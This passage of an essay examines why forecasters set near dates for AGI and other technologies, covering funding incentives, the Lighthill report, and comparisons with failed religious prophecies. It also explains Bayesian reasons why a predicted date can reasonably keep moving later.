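In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's narrow aims and its management. The organisers changed the leadership and put more effort into shared software, databases and brain atlases. When the project ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and nobody had simulated a human brain, but many researchers found the tools useful. Audétat explains that results can fall far short of what researchers promised, as long as they are convincing enough to win another round of funding. He adds that in some fields funding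 continues even without such results, as if researchers could postpone delivery for ever.

Joly describes another reason why promises become hard to drop. At first there are several ways to approach a problem. Advocates of one persuade funders that it is the best, so the others receive little money, and after some years the favoured option looks like the only one. In the 1980s molecular biologists who promoted genetically modified crops described conventional plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left. Nobody can know how well a neglected alternative would have done, so the advocates never have to show that their option was better.

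A shortage of money can also lead scientists to promise more. Audétat cites Ulrike Felt's study of how newspapers in four countries covered new superconductors (materials that conduct electricity without resistance) between 1987 and 1989. Researchers in Zurich had made an important early discovery, yet the Swiss, German and Austrian press mostly reported technical details. American newspapers wrote about technological dreams and a race with Japan. American universities felt a greater need for public support, and scientists could use press coverage when they negotiated for funds. The four countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

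### How near is near enough

None of this explains why the promised date should be close. For investors, part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose an investor wants a return of 20 per cent a year. The table shows what a certain payment of $100 billion would be worth to her today. (The sum is not arbitrary. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.)

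| Years until the payment | Value today |
|---|---|
| 2 | $69 billion |
| 5 | $40 billion |
| 10 | $16 billion |
| 20 | $2.6 billion |
| 50 | $11 million |

To an investor who heavily discounts future returns, a one in fifteen chance of a payout in five years can be worth slightly more than a certain payout of the same size in twenty. An entrepreneur who promises a near date can therefore win funding over a more cautious rival, even if the investor thinks the date is probably wrong.

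But a date can also be too close. If the technology is supposed to arrive in three months, the investor can wait to see whether it does before investing, and the entrepreneur will still be looking for funds when everyone finds out.

An unnamed senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. The executive said that if it were any further off, the company could not hire people from Jane Street, a trading firm that pays mathematicians very well, and if it were almost here, there would be no point in joining.

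That is much shorter than the twenty years Bostrom thought convenient, probably because the audiences differ. A professor seeking attention for an idea can wait a whole career, but a company needs somebody to leave a well-paid job this year. The remark is anonymous and may have been partly a joke, but it suggests one way the very near dates of 2026 could help the people who give them.

A company that keeps saying AGI will arrive "within a year" should soon lose credibility, but a loose definition of AGI can delay that. Shane Legg, who suggested the term and later co-founded DeepMind, has said that he had no especially clear definition in mind and didn't think he needed one. New products also help, since a company that misses AGI but releases a much better model can still point to progress that year.

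### Failings that researchers would soon overcome

The first AI researchers had much less to show. In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore (2020) analysed articles about AI from the 1950s to the early 1970s in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*, which many scientists and engineers read. They found that the articles' writers used ideas from other fields to describe what computers did, and presented the machines' failings as problems that researchers would soon solve.

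The two habits support each other. If a writer says that a program already "learns", a reader may suppose that more of the same kind of learning will produce human intelligence. If a critic then points out that the program can't understand a child's story, the writer can reply that it soon will, a claim the critic can't yet check.

In a 1966 *Scientific American* article, Minsky wrote that programs would evolve rapidly once they could really improve themselves. He said it was hard to tell how close researchers were to that point, but that the world would not be the same after it. Readers could easily conclude that the change might come soon, though Minsky had given no date that could prove wrong.

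Natale and Ballatore count controversy as part of what they call the AI myth. Critics such as Dreyfus helped make thinking computers a serious subject of debate.

A study of magazines can show what people read, but not whether it changed their minds or brought in money. Saying that researchers will overcome a difficulty is not always a trick. They did eventually overcome many of the difficulties of the 1960s, including Bar-Hillel's problem with the pen, but it was a mistake to say they would do so "shortly".

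### What missed promises cost

McCarthy explains in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the Science Research Council, the British government's main funder of university science, wanted help deciding which requests for AI money to grant. The council asked for an outside opinion from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, who said he had no previous acquaintance with AI.

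The council published his survey in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), with replies from four other scientists, including Michie. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but was much less impressed by the work on robots that was supposed to connect the two. Methods that succeeded on toy problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities a program had to search grew explosively with the size of the problem. He also concluded that no part of the field had yet had the major impact researchers had promised. McCarthy answered that AI researchers had known about this explosive growth from the start.

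After the report, the council concentrated its support for AI on a few universities. Michie's group at Edinburgh lost its robotics funding, though it had just built a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also cut its support for open-ended AI research in the 1970s. Moravec later recalled that his colleagues had promised DARPA far too much and delivered much less. He said they felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. His recollection fits van Lente's cycle. Congress also contributed to the cuts by telling the Defense Department in 1969 to pay only for research with a direct military purpose.

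The people who lost funding had often not made the promises. Most researchers in Michie's poll had expected a longer wait than Simon, but the British cuts affected cautious and optimistic researchers alike. Simon shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1975 and won his Nobel Prize three years later. He earned both for other work. Still, if one researcher benefits from an early date and the whole field later shares the funding cuts, early dates will probably remain common even when they harm the field.

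Joly thinks a popular business chart makes this worse. The chart, drawn by the consultancy Gartner, shows every new technology rising to a peak of excitement, falling into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovering. If disappointment is a natural stage for every technology, nobody has to answer for causing it.

Funding returned in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised broad advances in AI and new military abilities. Fear of Japanese competition helped win support for it. AI Now says everyone recognises the programme as a failure, and warns that it relied, like today's AI, on more computing power and data instead of new scientific ideas. That warning seems odd now, because adding computing power and data has since worked extremely well.

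Brown and Michael study how people use their memories of old promises to argue about new ones. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, says that pundits always argued that great inventions such as human flight would never happen. Critics instead recall the AI promises of the 1960s. Both sides choose examples that suit them, and neither set is a reason to expect AGI in any particular year.

### Whether a near date changes people's minds

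In the history of AI funding, the effect of a near date is almost impossible to separate from the effects of rivalry, available money or good research. An experiment can separate them by telling similar people different dates.

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a survey experiment with 2,440 American adults, published in *The Journal of Politics* as *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* They randomly assigned people to read that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group saw no date. They then asked about the risk to jobs and what the government should do. The dates had small effects. Even people who read that AI might match human abilities within a few years did not greatly change their expectations about jobs or demand many new policies.

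This is good evidence that one short text about a near date does little to alarm the public, but weaker evidence that dates don't matter to people who believe them. If only one reader in five found 2026 credible, the average effect would be about a fifth of the effect on those readers. Somebody deciding whether to leave a trading firm has also usually thought about AI for much longer than a survey takes, and has more to gain from being right.

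A near date may help a story to spread. In 2013 two Oxford economists, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that computers could automate 47 per cent of American jobs in the fairly near future. According to Audétat, a headline in the *Huffington Post* turned this into a forecast that 47 per cent of all jobs "will be automated by 2034", and the figure soon spread widely. In 2014 the Pew Research Center published experts' predictions that new jobs would offset the losses, but these had almost no effect on media coverage. A later review found about 200 reports on the future of work from 2013 to 2018, two-thirds of them from the last two years.

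The successful story had a date, a striking number and a frightening message, so we can't tell how much the date contributed. Audétat stresses the number and the pessimism. By 2018 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had estimated that only about 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk.

### The critics' case

Some critics of the AI industry believe that its leaders use near dates in the same way today, with far more money at stake. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, accepts that many AI researchers have achieved jaw-dropping results. His complaint is that the idea of AGI is too vague for any disappointment to refute. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and it fell short of what enthusiasts had hoped for, they moved their dates later and kept their belief. (A forecaster should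 usually move her date after bad news, so this alone proves little.)

Heaven's argument about money is more persuasive. In September 2025 OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a partnership worth up to $100 billion, with data centres that would draw at least ten gigawatts, about the output of ten nuclear reactors. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said on television that without such construction people would have to choose between a cure for cancer and free education. Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at a health-care company, called this a huge missed opportunity when speaking to Heaven, because there are real problems that engineers already know how to solve. The policy researcher Tina Law added that when companies present a technology as inevitable, people start to doubt that they could resist it.

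AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's energy use by saying that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway, so it is better to build the data centres and let AI solve it. AI Now replies that earlier advocates of technical fixes at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem. It also argues that the promise of AGI has a "market-preserving function", because as long as AGI always seems near, investors keep paying for computing on a scale that only a few companies can manage, and governments have an excuse not to regulate the AI that already exists.

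Some of AI Now's evidence is less convincing than it was. It cites scholars who hold that large models can only reflect and remix what people have made, which is hard to reconcile with the new proofs that AI has since helped mathematicians find. It also relies on a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Those researchers may still be right, but many would probably answer differently now.

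The objection to Schmidt's argument applies no matter how soon AGI arrives. Even if a superhuman machine designed a perfect carbon-free power station next year, governments would still have to agree on who pays for it and where to build it.

### What a motive proves

Defenders of AI companies can answer that investors are paying for products that already exist. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Growth that fast would attract investment even without any talk of AGI.

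That explains much of the spending, but not all of it. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. That was nearly nine times its revenue, so its backers were paying mainly for expected growth. They might have expected that growth from ordinary automation, without believing in AGI.

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is a clearer case. In March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was worth $30 billion, though it had no product. Its investors were relying on the company's promise and on Sutskever's reputation for keeping earlier ones.

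The reputation probably mattered a great deal, because near dates have brought other futurists little money. Hardly anybody paid for experiments on Drexler's assemblers, and de Grey received only a small fraction of what he asked for. This fits Joly's view that a promise has little chance unless specialists in the field support it. Drexler and de Grey had not convinced most of the scientists a cautious funder would ask.

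Some people also announce near dates because they want to slow AI down. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, expects AGI in perhaps five years, thinks superhuman AI would kill everybody, and wants the work to stop immediately. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares call for an international ban. Their dates are hard to explain as sales talk, because they want to prohibit the product, although organisations that warn of danger also need donations and attention.

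AI Now replies that such warnings help the industry anyway, because they make AI sound powerful and encourage a race with China. Some evidence supports this. According to MIT Technology Review, Yudkowsky is credited with introducing the investor Peter Thiel to DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became one of the company's first big backers. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. But Yudkowsky did not want these effects, so they don't show that he was insincere or wrong.

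The same reasoning applies to the executive who needs AGI to be a year away. Suppose he would tell recruits that it is, whether or not that was true. His statement then has a likelihood ratio of one, so someone who thought there was a 30 per cent chance of AGI within a year should still think so after hearing him. She should look at his evidence instead. His motive alone is no reason for her to lower her estimate.

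Lighthill made a remark of this kind in his own report. He mentioned a theory that men do creative work to make up for being unable to bear children, and joked that building robots would be the ideal compensation. Even if it is partly true, that theory has no bearing on whether the robots would work, whereas his argument about the explosion of possibilities does.

People who share a motive also don't always predict the same date. In March 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected human-level AI in five to ten years, while some of his competitors were saying two. They were all trying to hire the same few researchers, so the need for recruits can't explain the difference. The need for investors might explain it, since Google can pay for its AI research from advertising revenue.

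## The comparison with religious prophecy, and what happens when a date passes

Many people who expect the singularity soon are not raising money for a company or relying on a grant. Some scholars of religion think the idea appeals to them partly because it resembles the much older belief that God will soon end this world and begin a better one. Religious groups have been setting dates for that event for centuries, and researchers have studied what some of them did when the date passed and nothing happened.

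### Apocalyptic AI

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compared books by Moravec, Kurzweil and a few other popular writers with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. Almost all the modern writers reject the God of the Bible, but Geraci, who teaches religious studies, found that they promise much the same things:

| Element | Ancient texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
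|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | The mind, which matters, against the body, which holds it back |
| Alienation | Good people suffer | People learn slowly, forget quickly and soon die |
| A new world | God's kingdom | Cyberspace, home to intelligent machines and copied human minds |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Robot bodies, and later virtual ones |
| Resurrection | God raises the dead | Machines simulate dead people closely enough to bring them back |
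| A fixed course | God's plan | Evolution and exponential progress |
| Nearness | God will act soon | The change will come within decades |

The first four elements make up Geraci's definition of "Apocalyptic AI". The match with religious prophecy is loose in places, since a weak memory is not a form of evil and Kurzweil's story has no wicked people to defeat. Geraci also notes that some of the writers differ. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies.

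Geraci collected evidence that these ideas were popular. In a survey that he advertised on a robotics website and elsewhere, 30 per cent of robot hobbyists had read at least one of the books. More than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 places on Singularity University's graduate programme. *Rolling Stone* profiled Kurzweil, and in 2007 a US congressional committee cited him and discussed the singularity in a report on nanotechnology. *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, published a special report on the singularity in 2008, though most of the contributors thought it was very far off or impossible.

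This is good evidence that many people had heard of the singularity by 2010, but much weaker evidence that they liked it because of its religious structure. Someone might read Kurzweil only because computers kept getting faster. Even at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed such claims.

Geraci points to Japan to show that religion matters. In Shinto, Japan's native religion, spiritual power can be present in rocks, trees and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rites for them. Geraci thinks this helps explain why the Japanese welcome robots into ordinary life, while American writers hope that robots will help them escape it. But Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci asks for much more data. A better test would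 compare people within one country to see whether those raised in churches that expect the end of the world find the singularity more believable than others do.

### Kurzweil and Hal Lindsey

Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, instead compares Kurzweil with a modern writer, the American evangelical Hal Lindsey. In 1970 Lindsey and Carole Carlson published *The Late Great Planet Earth*, which described the end of the world in detail. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus says that "this generation" will not pass away until the events he describes have taken place. Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948. He counted a generation as about forty years, so these events could all happen by about 1988.

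Lindsey expected that Christ would first lift all true believers into the sky, an event known as the rapture. Seven years of turmoil would follow, then a thousand years of peace, and finally God would remake the universe. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, with the singularity at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through matter until the whole universe is intelligent. Kurzweil also mentions a suggestion that advanced civilisations create new universes and leave this one, which reminded Cole-Turner of the rapture.

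The theologian Cole-Turner finds that the two men agree on three points: the changes will come within a generation, they will come in distinct stages, and we can know the stages in advance. Both also think the process has visibly begun, Lindsey because of events in the Middle East and Kurzweil because of progress in computing. But Lindsey's date was 18 years away when he published it, while Kurzweil's date, 2045, was 40 years away when he published *The Singularity Is Near*.

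Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree about what brings the change. Lindsey thinks technology mostly makes things worse and only God can rescue us. Kurzweil thinks technology will rescue us, and something like a god appears only at the end. Cole-Turner thinks Vinge is closer to Lindsey than Kurzweil is, because Vinge warned that superhuman intelligence might not be kind to us.

Their reasons for the dates differ even more. Lindsey's date depends on one interpretation of one verse, and a reader in 1980 could not have measured whether it was on track. Kurzweil's depends partly on the price of computing, which anyone can look up.

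### Varieties of secular millennialism

Millennialism originally meant the belief that Christ will reign on earth for a thousand years, but scholars now use the word for any expectation of a coming golden age. The technological kind includes both the belief that technology will perfect human life and the belief that it will destroy us, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in CDAMM, a reference work on such movements.

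*The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) traces these hopes to long before the computer. Francis Bacon's novel *New Atlantis* (1626) describes scientists who work on "the prolongation of life". In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet and Benjamin Franklin thought that people would eventually conquer disease and death. Hughes also finds similar promises outside Christianity, including a Buddhist text in which a future Buddha brings a kingdom without war or want, where people live for 80,000 years. This counts somewhat against Geraci's view that Jewish and Christian beliefs produced the modern version. People almost everywhere would like to live longer in a better world, so some of the resemblance may come from shared wishes rather than inherited beliefs.

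Hughes is a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, and he describes sharp divisions among his fellow believers. The Extropians, a group that formed in California in the late 1980s, thought technology would soon make governments irrelevant. The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom co-founded in the late 1990s, was more academic and less millennial. "Singularitarians" organise their hopes or fears around the singularity, and most of them expect it by 2050. Only a minority of transhumanists agree with them. (In a 2010 poll that Hughes cites, 41 per cent of Americans expected Jesus to return by the same year.)

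Singularitarians disagree about what will happen after the Singularity. Kurzweil is optimistic for nearly everyone. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis fears that machines will turn on us. Moravec expects our robot descendants to leave us behind, and thinks that people who stay on Earth too long may be consumed for their matter and energy. Hughes calls Yudkowsky's institute "messianic" because in 2012 it hoped to build a friendly AI that would protect everyone from unfriendly AI.

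According to Hughes, most Singularitarians think wars, bans and energy crises are unlikely to stop the singularity, much as believers in prophecy think people cannot change God's plan. He found that most Singularitarians angrily reject comparisons with religion, but some welcome them. The Mormon Transhumanist Association matches the singularity to Mormon prophecy point by point. Kurzweil joked about the likeness by including a picture of himself as a street-corner prophet in his 2005 book.

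### What the comparison can explain

The comparison with religious prophecy may help explain why the singularity attracts people who don't work in AI. A promise to end death can matter to anyone, and a near date gives people a reason to act now. Believers also gain a community, with books and meetings, and an important part to play in history. If so, the number of people who believe in the singularity is poor evidence that it is near, because many would find the idea attractive even if it were far off.

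But a prediction can resemble a religious hope and still be true. Condorcet's idea that science would conquer disease also sounded like a promise of salvation, and since his time life expectancy in rich countries has more than doubled. His prediction about death hasn't come true so far, but many of his others have. To show that the singularity is far off, a critic therefore has to find a fault in the argument for it, such as a trend that will stop or an ability that more computing power won't provide.

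The comparison also doesn't fit every forecaster. Someone who extends the trend in METR's time horizon and concludes that AI will automate programming by 2029 may have no view about copied minds, new bodies or raising the dead. Of the features on Geraci's list, her forecast has only nearness and perhaps large change. If those two were enough to make a prediction religious, many ordinary predictions about war or climate would be religious too.

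Hughes quotes a list of differences between belief in the singularity and religious prophecy that somebody, presumably a Singularitarian, added to Wikipedia. The list has four points, some better than others: people will cause the singularity, its outcome is uncertain, believers will have no special privileges, and evidence supports the belief.

The appeal to evidence is a good answer when the forecaster really uses data. Lindsey thought he had evidence, but his newspaper cuttings would have fitted many other timetables. The uncertain outcome is also a real difference, at least for some believers. In Revelation the faithful survive the end of the world, whereas Yudkowsky now thinks superhuman AI would kill everybody, including those who predicted it. The point about special privileges is less convincing. Hughes thinks most Singularitarians expect that they and other technically skilled people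 will be among the lucky ones who merge with the machines.

Advocates can also say that events could prove their predictions wrong. That is true of Kurzweil's prediction for 2029, but it was equally true of Lindsey's for 1988, which passed without a rapture. A testable date separates science from prophecy only if people are willing to change their minds when the prediction fails.

### The group that waited for flying saucers

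The best-known study of a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife in suburban Chicago, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

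The psychologists predicted that a failed prophecy would make some believers recruit harder. Holding a belief that conflicts with plain facts is uncomfortable, a state that Festinger called cognitive dissonance. People can reduce the discomfort by abandoning the belief, but that is hard for someone who has given up a job or a reputation for it. They can also persuade others to share it, since a belief seems more likely to be true if many people hold it. The psychologists expected this response under five conditions. The believers had to be deeply convinced and to have done something for the belief that was hard to undo. The belief had to be specific enough for events to refute, and events had to refute it unmistakably. Each believer also needed the support of others.

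To test this, the three men and several paid observers joined the group and pretended to believe. They reported that before the date, Martin and her followers made little effort to recruit and turned away most reporters. On the night of 20 December the group waited for the saucers, and none came. Early the next morning Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Her followers then telephoned the newspapers, and on Christmas Eve they sang carols outside and hoped the saucers would still come. The psychologists concluded that the failed prediction had strengthened the group's belief.

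### What the archives show

Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) compared the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive in Michigan had recently unsealed, and with UFO magazines of the time. Kelly, who is not the Kevin Kelly of the Maes-Garreau law, argues that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it.

He found that the group had been recruiting for months. In April 1954 Martin's messages already told her to spread the news. Her chief follower, a doctor named Charles Laughead, sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers in August. The psychologists wrote that apparently none of them printed it, but a UFO magazine did in September, along with plans for a book of Martin's teachings.

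The psychologists also described similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, a cemetery plot salesman came to the house, and Martin and a follower explained the prophecy to him for over an hour. The book treats this as a curiosity. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when first predicted, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, which the book presents as an example of the group's recruiting technique.

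The researchers interfered as well. Martin thought Riecken had great spiritual importance and called him "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead talked about how much he had given up and said "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened, began to write, and produced the message about the cancelled flood.

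The study can't show what the group would have done if left alone. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up about a third of its members. One observer had also invented a dream in which a shining man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as confirmation of the prophecy.

Thomas Kelly's claim that belief quickly died is less well supported. The group broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later taught new followers under another name, and the 24 volumes of her teachings that they published contain no defense of the prophecy. But she and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space, and the historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs actually deepened. Kelly replies, in effect, that by the psychologists' own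 standard only belief in the failed prophecy counts. Both men can be right, because people may give up a date but keep the worldview that produced it.

Dissonance theory does not depend on Martin's group. In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones and a co-author point to thousands of later experiments. In one, Christians read an article suggesting that Jesus was not the son of God, and those who thought it was genuine came to believe more strongly in his divinity. Harmon-Jones and her co-author add that the theory never predicted that belief would always strengthen after a failed prophecy, or that the stronger belief would last for ever. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it does not show what usually happens to groups when a prophecy fails.

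### What other groups did

Most researchers who looked for increased recruiting after a failed prophecy did not find it. In studies listed by Thomas Kelly, a Pentecostal group did not start trying to win converts, a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and the Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their predicted dates passed. Still, the Witnesses have survived several failed dates and have millions of members, so a group can last even if it recruits less for a while.

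In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, Melton (1985) thinks that religious groups normally survive a failed prophecy. He argues that a prophecy is only one part of a religion, which also offers rituals, friendships and a general account of the world. He starts from three responses that the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt had described. Believers may set a new date, blame someone for the delay, or say that the prophecy came true after all. Melton thinks the last response is the most common in the long run, and that believers come to say the event happened invisibly.

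His main example is the Universal Link, a network of groups that expected a spectacular revelation "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. When nothing happened, one of their leaders explained that people had taken the words too literally. A year later she reported a great outpouring of cosmic energy, a claim that no observation could have disproved.

In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a holy child called Shiloh. She showed signs of pregnancy, but no child came, and she died soon afterwards. Her follower George Turner said that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most believers stayed. Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820. When Shiloh didn't appear, Turner lost his authority to a rival who put the return off indefinitely.

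Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, disputes the idea that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. He argues that scholars find surviving groups more easily than dead ones. Suppose a hundred groups predict the end of the world, and eighty break up when it doesn't come. If scholars hear about all twenty survivors but only one in ten of the others, they will know of 28 groups and conclude that 71 per cent survived, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Kelly finds that even in the published cases, the most common outcome is that the group ends. Of five groups that Melton counted as survivors, Kelly says, two broke up at once and a third lost many of its members.

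He also argues that groups do better basing their dates on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on one person's revelations. When a date fails, believers can decide that their leader misread the Bible. If the same holds for futurists, belief in the singularity should easily survive the failure of Kurzweil's dates, because his readers can decide that he misjudged a trend and still trust the trend.

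### Responses to a missed date

Futurists have responded in most of the same ways:

| Response | Religious case | Futurist or technological case |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | Most of Martin's followers drifted away | The American government stopped most funding for machine translation after 1966, when Dostert's "five years" had long passed |
| Promise more | The disputed claim about Martin's group | Moravec's colleagues missed their promises to DARPA and made bigger ones |
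| Set a new date | Turner expected Shiloh in 1820 | Musk named the end of 2025, and later the end of 2027 for a possibly harder achievement |
| Blame an obstacle | Martin spoke of dark forces attacking the group | The Extropians blamed government regulation for slow progress |
| Say that people prevented it | Martin's group had spread enough light to stop the flood | Programmers had repaired the software before the year 2000 |
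| Say that it came true | Shiloh was born and went to heaven | Kurzweil judged 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 correct or essentially correct |
| Admit the error and revise | Martin later said that nobody could know the hour | Moravec published his old dates and explained why he had changed them |

These cases take the same form, but some of the predictions were better founded than others. Many people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because their software stored only the last two digits of the year. CDAMM notes that very few problems occurred. Programmers could point to specific faults they had found and fixed, whereas Martin had no such evidence. The fears were probably still exaggerated, since countries that had done much less to prepare also had few serious failures.

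Blaming an obstacle can be fair too, particularly if the forecaster named it beforehand. De Grey had made funding a condition of his date for mice, so blaming a shortage of money when he missed it was consistent with his forecast. The Extropians' complaint about regulation is harder to assess because they had not said how fast progress would be without it.

Another possible response is to stop mentioning the prediction. Martin's later followers knew almost nothing about the failed flood prophecy. Futurists probably drop failed predictions too, but such cases are hard to document because there is no statement to quote.

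Open revision is easy to confuse with reinterpretation because in both cases the predictor explains what happened and keeps the larger belief. A predictor who revises openly says that the old prediction was wrong and describes what she has learned. Moravec said that he had stopped expecting anyone to pay for a giant machine, so his readers could judge his new date by whether the new assumption about money was better. Someone who reinterprets a prediction changes its meaning so that it was right all along. Laughead did this when he suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", so he had no reason to trust Martin's messages any less.

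Kurzweil's score for 2009 falls between the two. His predictions were about visible things that other people could check, and a prediction that comes true slightly late deserves some credit. But he decided for himself which near misses were "essentially correct", and nobody who had predicted the opposite had to agree.

Kurzweil will have less freedom to explain away a missed prediction at the end of 2029. If no machine has passed the Turing test by then under the rules of his bet with Kapor, he will lose the bet, however he explains the result.

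## When it is reasonable for a predicted date to move

Futurists often name a new date when the old one passes, as George Turner did when Shiloh failed to appear. In some circumstances an honest forecaster has to name a later date every year, even though this can look like stubbornness.

### Fusion and the radioactive atom

Since the 1950s, physicists have been trying to generate power from nuclear fusion, the reaction that heats the sun. According to an old joke, fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'* describes an unsuccessful search for the joke's origin, though one researcher's account of it goes back to the 1960s.

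The joke implies that fusion researchers have no idea when they will succeed. One reply is that the expected decay of a radioactive atom also stays the same number of years away. An atom of promethium-145 has an even chance of decaying within about 18 years. If it has not decayed by then, it has an even chance of decaying within the next 18, because the odds do not depend on the atom's age.

A receding date does not by itself prove that the forecaster made an error. Suppose a technology depends on one insight that might come to somebody in any year. Its hazard rate is the chance that it arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. If that rate stays at about 3.5 per cent, the chance of going n years without arrival is 0.965ⁿ, which falls to about a half after twenty years, so the median wait is twenty years. If ten years pass without the technology arriving, the median wait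 is still twenty years, because the hazard rate has not changed. The median date has moved from year 20 to year 30, even though the forecaster knew the exact rate.

The comparison with atoms is limited in two ways. Physicists do not predict the year in which a particular atom will decay, and if they did and kept postponing the date, people would be right to doubt their physics. Physicists also know the hazard rate, because they have observed enormous numbers of identical atoms decay. Fusion power can arrive for the first time only once, so its rate cannot be estimated that way.

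### Learning the rate by waiting

A forecaster who does not know the hazard rate can learn about it from the wait. Suppose she thinks it averages 5 per cent a year but could be much lower or higher. If she spreads her belief over the possible rates in a mathematically convenient way (an exponential distribution), the chance that the technology has not arrived after t years is

b / (b + t)

where b is one divided by the average rate, or 20 years. The median wait at the start is twenty years, because 20/(20 + 20) is a half. If nothing has come after ten years, high rates look less likely than before, and b rises to 30. The median wait is now thirty years, so the date has moved from year 20 to year 40. Ten years of waiting have cost her twenty years, and she has followed Bayes' theorem exactly.

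*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) recommends a similar formula for forecasters who know even less. The traditional rule, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats time as a series of trials, and its answer depends on how long each trial is. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, the rule gives a 67 per cent chance of another quiet decade if each trial lasts a decade, but 52 per cent if each lasts a year. Sevilla and Erdil remove this inconsistency by putting the chance of no success in the next t years, after T years without success, at T/(T + t). The median further wait therefore always equals the time already spent waiting.

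In *Fusion power's future*, the plasma physicist Turchi (2022) recalls almost exactly this pattern from sixty years in the field. He describes fusion as a problem in which "the only time scale is the elapsed time". The reactor was said to be ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty, and thirty years away when they were thirty.

Published predictions fit the pattern less neatly. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy*, collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 and fitted a curve to their estimates of how many years it would take for a first plant to supply a grid. On that curve, the plant was 19.3 years away in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. The expected year therefore moved from about 2011 to 2030 and then to 2040, where it stayed from 2012 to 2022. This is only modest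 evidence that the date has stopped moving, because the curve accounts for about a third of the variation in the estimates and Takeda has co-founded a fusion company. Takeda and colleagues also counted about a dozen versions of the joke itself, mostly about commercial plants, as sincere expectations.

Rules based only on elapsed time give bad estimates when a forecaster knows something else about how long the process takes. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's rule, which has the same form, for leaving out such knowledge. The rule would give a ninety-year-old an even chance of reaching 180. Likewise, if a fusion plant takes ten years to build and nobody has started one, the chance of having one within five years is close to zero, however long people have waited.

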